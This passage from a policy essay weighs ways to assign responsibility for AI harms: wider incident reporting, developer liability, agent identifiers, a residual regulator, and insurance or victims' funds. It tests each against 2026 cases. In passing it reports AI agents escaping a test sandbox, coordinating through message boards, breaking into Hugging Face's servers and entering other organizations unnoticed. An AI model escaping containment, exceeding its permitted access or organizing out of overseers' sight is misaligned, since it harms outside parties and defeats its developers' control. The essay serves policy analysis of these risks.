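A shortage of skilled staff is the most convincing explanation for the OTS's poor supervision of AIG. The federal mapping study similarly suggests that policymakers may write little about some AI risks because they know their expertise is limited. But understaffing can only explain why a body misses something that is clearly within its remit. Hiring more people at the AI Office would not have extended its reporting rules to OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

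The remaining possibility is that these risks are simply new. Legislation is slow, and one enacted provision in the mapping study took 664 days from proposal to passage. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* adds a dilemma that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but control has become slow and expensive by the time the harms are clear.

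Novelty doesn't fully explain these gaps, because some persist long after people understand the problem. The gap over HFCs eventually closed as people learned more, but the ozone treaty still leaves out nitrous oxide, 17 years after researchers showed how much damage it does. Governments have known about emissions from international shipping for even longer.

Most of the AI cases date from 2026, so it is too early to rule out novelty as an explanation. The state laws on AI incidents will provide a test, because from January 2027 three states will use the same unclear definition of an incident. Legislators may need a session or two to fix it, but if it is unchanged several years later, novelty will no longer be a good explanation.

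## Proposals for giving these risks an owner

Arnold and Llerena, who found it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, have a proposal that legislators could use to repair the three states' definition of an incident. Other proposals would make developers liable, give agents identifiers, create a new regulator or set up a fund for victims.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

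Arnold and Llerena would revise the trigger for reporting so that developers must report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That could be something unexpected, a sign of advanced ability in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, or a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary, and nobody would have to be hurt first. The rule would also cover unreleased models.

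An agency could update the triggers by regulation and investigate when a first report left out too much. It might ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the developer had seen similar incidents before, and when the developer planned to restart testing.

The question about earlier incidents would have been the most useful in 2026. OpenAI's first warning about its agents' messages, in late May, would probably have qualified under the proposed rule as both unexpected and a security failure. With a 15-day deadline, a report would have reached California by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A report on the German wiki could have followed in early July, giving one official two accounts of agents organizing through message boards. The official could have asked OpenAI about the pattern, but only OpenAI could have stopped the test.

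Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden on companies by letting them cover many incidents, including events like the Hugging Face breach, in periodic reports. But a quarterly report on April to June, due in mid-July, would have arrived just after the break-in. They also suggest an immediate short notice followed by a full report, which fits this case much better.

Proponents of a broad rule argue that it would not bury officials in trivial reports if each report were short, and that legislators can keep narrow definitions for duties that demand more work. This seems right. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and an analyst could read 80 one-page notices in a few days.

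A report also has to reach somebody who can use it. Some state laws restrict what officials may pass on about companies' internal use of AI, a restriction Arnold and Llerena find hard to justify. By contrast, Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, the AI Office could warn an American agency about a model used in both the EU and the US.

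All of this depends on the company noticing the incident and describing it honestly. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for more examination of models, both before companies use them internally and before they release them.

### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

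| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who examines models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main control | Binding safety standards | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release |
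| Stage | Discussion draft, 2 December | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced 3 December |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original bill aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised version.

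The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities.

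The bills would have affected the Hugging Face case at different points. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies before release, but OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage. The bill's sponsor also favors independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models before a company uses them internally, so an outsider might have heard about the warnings in May. But the breach happened during a test, so more testing would have helped only if somebody had also checked the sandbox.

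Timing is the biggest weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it came out, those measures would not have started until June 2028. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

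### Liability for what nobody intended

The SAFE AI Act also contains a liability rule, which Hashim and colleagues describe as holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Trahan has a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

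A rule about unintended actions would settle the question that the Hugging Face case left open. Hugging Face would mainly have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and caused a loss, without having to prove intent or carelessness. OpenAI would have known this on 27 June, when its staff decided the evaluation could continue, and the possible losses to outsiders would have been a reason to pause it.

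The rule would do much less about the two shops' pricing agents, because keeping a price at $15 is not obviously an action "against" anyone and both agents did what their owners wanted. The rule would also be hard to apply to the hobbyist who fine-tuned an open-weight model. A court would have to decide whether the developer is the start-up that trained the model or the hobbyist, and only the start-up is likely to have any money.

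Compensation can also be too small to change a developer's behavior. Suppose a test causes a breach that costs the victim $2 million, but the test also had a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage. That chance is an expected loss of $10 million, which no victim can claim because the larger damage did not happen. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for this reason. A court would charge the developer for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. But someone would have to estimate the probability of the larger damage, and each side's experts would produce very different numbers.

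Liability bills could help with model chains too. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill covering both developers and deployers, would require foreign providers of AI systems to register an agent. A customer harmed by a foreign company's system would then at least know where to send the claim.

The main objection to liability is that developers cannot foresee everything their models might do, so it could punish careful companies and discourage useful products. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would instead give certain developers immunity from civil lawsuits. Supporters of liability can reply that somebody bears the loss either way, and the developer is better placed than Hugging Face to prevent it. This reply is strong for a developer's own tests but weaker when a customer has given the model new tools and instructions, because the developer then controls only part of the result.

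In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and to prove that an AI system caused their loss. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the incidents of 2026 revived the debate over liability, including for harm done during testing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into.

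### When a company is better off not knowing

Liability can also discourage the record-keeping that other remedies depend on. Reed and colleagues argue that good internal governance produces detailed evidence that regulators can use against the firm. A firm that monitors its AI closely has to intervene when it finds a problem, and it gives up the plausible claim of ignorance that it could make if it barely monitored.

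One discovery can reveal breaches of several laws or rules. Reed and colleagues give the example of a firm whose financial regulator requires it to monitor an AI system. If the firm finds bias, it may have broken financial rules, data protection law and the EU AI Act.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer without good records has a 10% chance each year of an incident that costs outsiders $10 million. Good records would cut the chance to 6%, because staff would learn from near misses. But they would also raise a victim's chance of tracing the harm to the developer from 30% to 90%, and of proving carelessness from 20% to 60%.

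| Expected yearly cost | Poor records | Good records |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Developer's bill if the victim must prove carelessness | $200,000 | $360,000 |
| Developer's bill if it always pays | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| Developer's bill if it pays whenever the victim can trace the harm | $300,000 | $540,000 |

If victims have to prove carelessness and already know whom to sue, the developer pays $160,000 more if it keeps good records, even though outsiders suffer $400,000 less harm. If the developer always pays for the harm, good records save it $400,000. This is a good argument for strict liability, which does not depend on what the developer knew. But in practice a developer doesn't always pay, because victims may not know whom to sue. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and without Anthropic's own records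 they would have had nobody to sue. When victims can identify the developer only through its own records, keeping good records costs it money again, even under strict liability.

The cases offer mixed evidence for the argument. The reported resistance inside OpenAI to a wider investigation of its agents supports it, though the company disputes part of that account. But Anthropic searched its logs and published what it found, although no law clearly required it to. A company may prefer disclosing an incident to having journalists discover it.

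To reduce the problem, lawmakers can set a minimum standard for records, and courts can presume that records a developer failed to keep would have counted against it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that a company is not harmed by looking hard for problems. Reed and colleagues cite the UK's data protection regulator, whose policy is to consider self-reporting when deciding how to respond to a breach. NTIA, a US government agency, asks in *Liability rules and standards* whether firms that do this kind of work should get a safe harbor, meaning legal protection if they meet certain conditions.

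American aviation has had a safe harbor of this kind since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI version could protect a developer that promptly reported agents reaching the internet, but not one whose agents went on to break into another company. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder, though, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and the details could easily identify one.

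### Tying agents to people

A company's internal records don't help a wiki moderator who doesn't know which company to ask, a problem that agent identifiers address. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems that would link an agent's actions to a person or company, certify facts about the agent, and help people detect and undo harm.

Suppose a company gives each of its agents a digital credential. When an agent visits a website, it sends the credential with its request, and the site checks the company's digital signature to confirm that the credential is genuine. The site may see only a code and a contact address. If the agent causes trouble, the site sends the code to the company, which looks up who was running the agent. A court could order the company to reveal the name, but ordinary websites would never see it.

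Traceable identity for agents has wide support among researchers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include it among ten principles for managing agents, in a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They also conclude that no single party can make agents safe and reliable, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. Practices for systems with many agents are among the least mature.

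On the German wiki, the moderator could have used a credential in June to learn that the posts came from OpenAI and where to complain. Outside researchers would not have had to infer the source in August from the agents' names and internet addresses. OpenAI would have had to attach the credential to all traffic leaving its network, because it apparently did not expect these agents to post anything. A credential would have helped Hugging Face less, since agents that escape through a software flaw may also escape the system that labels them.

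Identifiers would help most with the clinic's crashed booking page. The clinic can already limit how often each internet address loads the page, but one person can use many addresses and a whole office may share one. If each credential belonged to one patient, the clinic could, without involving a regulator, allow every patient one check a minute, however many agents that patient was running.

Open-weight models are the weakness of agent credentials, because someone who runs an agent on their own computer can leave the credential out. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so an unlabeled agent can be nearly as capable as a labeled one. Goemans and colleagues add that a smaller model can partly catch up if its user lets it compute for longer.

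Supporters can reply that the website does the checking. A bank can refuse any agent without a credential, whatever model it runs on. This works well for banks, which already verify their customers, but less well for a public wiki, which exists to let strangers edit. An agent without a credential can also pretend to be human. To prevent this, a site would have to make people prove who they are, which would be a serious loss of privacy for the sake of catching a few agents.

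Cloud companies could also help. Goemans and colleagues list cloud governance among the approaches that should complement rules for models. A hobbyist can run one agent at home, but anyone who wants to run thousands will usually have to rent computers, and the cloud company will have a customer account that can be traced.

### A regulator for whatever is left over

Knowing who runs an agent does not oblige anyone to act. A *residual mandate* is a legal duty to deal with any risk that no other body covers. The EU already has something like this for consumer goods. Toys have their own safety law, and the General Product Safety Regulation covers goods that have no specific law, such as candles.

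Current AI proposals come close to this idea without adopting it. The regulator in the three congressional bills would oversee frontier models, but not the start-up's smaller open-weight model or most of what happened on Moltbook. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is a council of four regulators that coordinate but keep separate powers. It suits overlaps, where one regulator has to act first, better than gaps, because coordination cannot give its members a power that none of them has.

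A residual mandate for AI could begin with a single office to receive complaints, whether from the wiki's moderator, the clinic or a rejected job applicant. The office would have a fixed period, say a month, to name the authority responsible for the problem. If no authority had the power to act, the office would have to deal with the problem itself. Naming one authority would also resolve the volunteer's dilemma, in which each regulator waits for another to act.

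This would supply the missing duty for agents with many owners. If thousands of agents kept crashing booking pages, the office could ask agent makers to build in a slower default or, if the law allowed, order them to. It would still depend on others for information and could not switch off copies of OpenClaw on people's own computers.

A residual body could duplicate the work of existing authorities. Reed and colleagues point out that an EU bank using AI for credit scoring is already subject to data protection law, the AI Act, equality law and several sets of financial rules, which require it to answer incompatible questions about the same system. A residual body that investigated everything would make this overlap worse, but it would add little if it had to stay out of any case another authority had accepted.

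Concentrated power is a more serious worry. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a bill that would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, and only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. A single agency is easy to identify and can act fast, but it can also make a bad decision unchecked. In June, the same department took two Anthropic models offline worldwide with a private letter that no other agency had reviewed. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by making emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a court or a second agency confirms them.

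The body might also have a duty but too few skilled staff, as happened with AIG's supervisor. Reed and colleagues suspect that only the major AI providers employ enough people able to analyze risks across a whole system, and suggest that the law might require the providers to do the analysis. That would solve the staffing problem, but the supervisor would then rely on the companies it supervises. They also cite a recommendation that the UK's financial regulator build a supervisory system out of AI agents to spot patterns that no single firm can see. Such a system could read far more records than human staff, but it might miss faults it shares with the models it checks.

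### Insurance and a fund for victims

Some victims will never find out who harmed them, whatever the regulator does. British drivers must buy insurance, but some don't, and others drive away after a crash. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by insurers, compensates people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar arrangement for AI could combine compulsory insurance for known companies with a fund for cases where nobody can identify an AI agent's operator.

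Weil recommends compulsory insurance alongside liability, so that a developer cannot escape a large claim by going bankrupt. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout draws on the example of nuclear power. Each American nuclear operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators have to contribute, which gives them a financial reason to care about one another's safety.

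A fund's cost could be modest at first. If it paid out $50 million a year and developers had combined revenue of $250 billion, a levy of 0.02% of revenue would cover the payouts. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay $10 million. A victim would have to show that an AI agent probably caused the loss and that a reasonable search had found no operator. If investigators later identified the operator, the fund could recover the money from the operator.

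The fund would suit someone who lost their savings to an agent running on an altered open-weight model. It would do little for the wiki's moderator, who lost a few hours of work. If offenders have put someone's image into sexual pictures, money can pay for counseling and legal help, but it cannot remove the copies.

A flat levy gives developers no reason to be careful, because a careless company pays the same as a careful one with equal revenue. Insurers could partly fix this by charging riskier companies higher premiums. They could also inspect a developer's sandbox before agreeing to cover the company, and refuse if the sandbox had an indirect link to the internet. Payment processors already had this sort of influence over Civitai.

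The main objection is that insurers don't yet know how to price these risks. They set premiums from records of past claims, and agents that act on their own have produced hardly any. One fault in a popular model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day, but insurance works best when losses are independent. In January 2026, standard American wording for business liability insurance gained optional exclusions for generative AI, which suggests that at least some insurers would rather avoid the risk than price it.

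Supporters of mandatory insurance can answer that the law could require limited cover at first, with the government or an industry pool paying for larger losses. Wider incident reporting would also give insurers the data they lack. But if the government covers the largest losses without charging for it, developers have less reason to be careful.

### Which conditions each remedy supplies

| Remedy | Mainly supplies | Most useful for | Least useful for |
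|---|---|---|---|
| Wider reporting | Information | Hugging Face breach, German wiki | Agents nobody can trace |
| Developer liability | Duty | Tests that harm outsiders | Two shops' pricing agents |
| Agent identifiers | Information | German wiki, the clinic | Open-weight agents run at home |
| Residual mandate | Duty, and power if the law grants it | Agents with many owners | Model copies already downloaded |
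| Insurance | Some information and power, through insurers | Known companies that might go bankrupt | Hobbyists who buy no cover |
| Victims' fund | None of the three | Losses caused by untraceable agents | Preventing harm |

Several of these remedies work badly alone. California's Office of Emergency Services could receive an excellent report in June and still have no way to pause a test. Liability gives OpenAI a reason to pause the test, but only if its staff connect the warnings, and a duty to write reports would encourage them to do so. Reporting and liability together would probably have been enough for the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI already had the power to pause the test.

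The pricing agents need a different remedy. The UK's competition regulator would first have to suspect a problem, and none of the proposals would obviously help it do so. Incident reports would not reveal the problem, because nothing has gone wrong at either shop. A residual body might notice if it collected complaints about prices, but customers who overpay by a few dollars rarely complain.

No remedy lets anyone recall an altered open-weight model, so any control has to come before release. Bengio and colleagues recommend deliberately retraining a model to be harmful before publishing it, to see what others could turn it into. They describe careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. The hypothetical start-up could do both, but it would have to pay for them itself, and a rule that applies only to the largest models would not require either.
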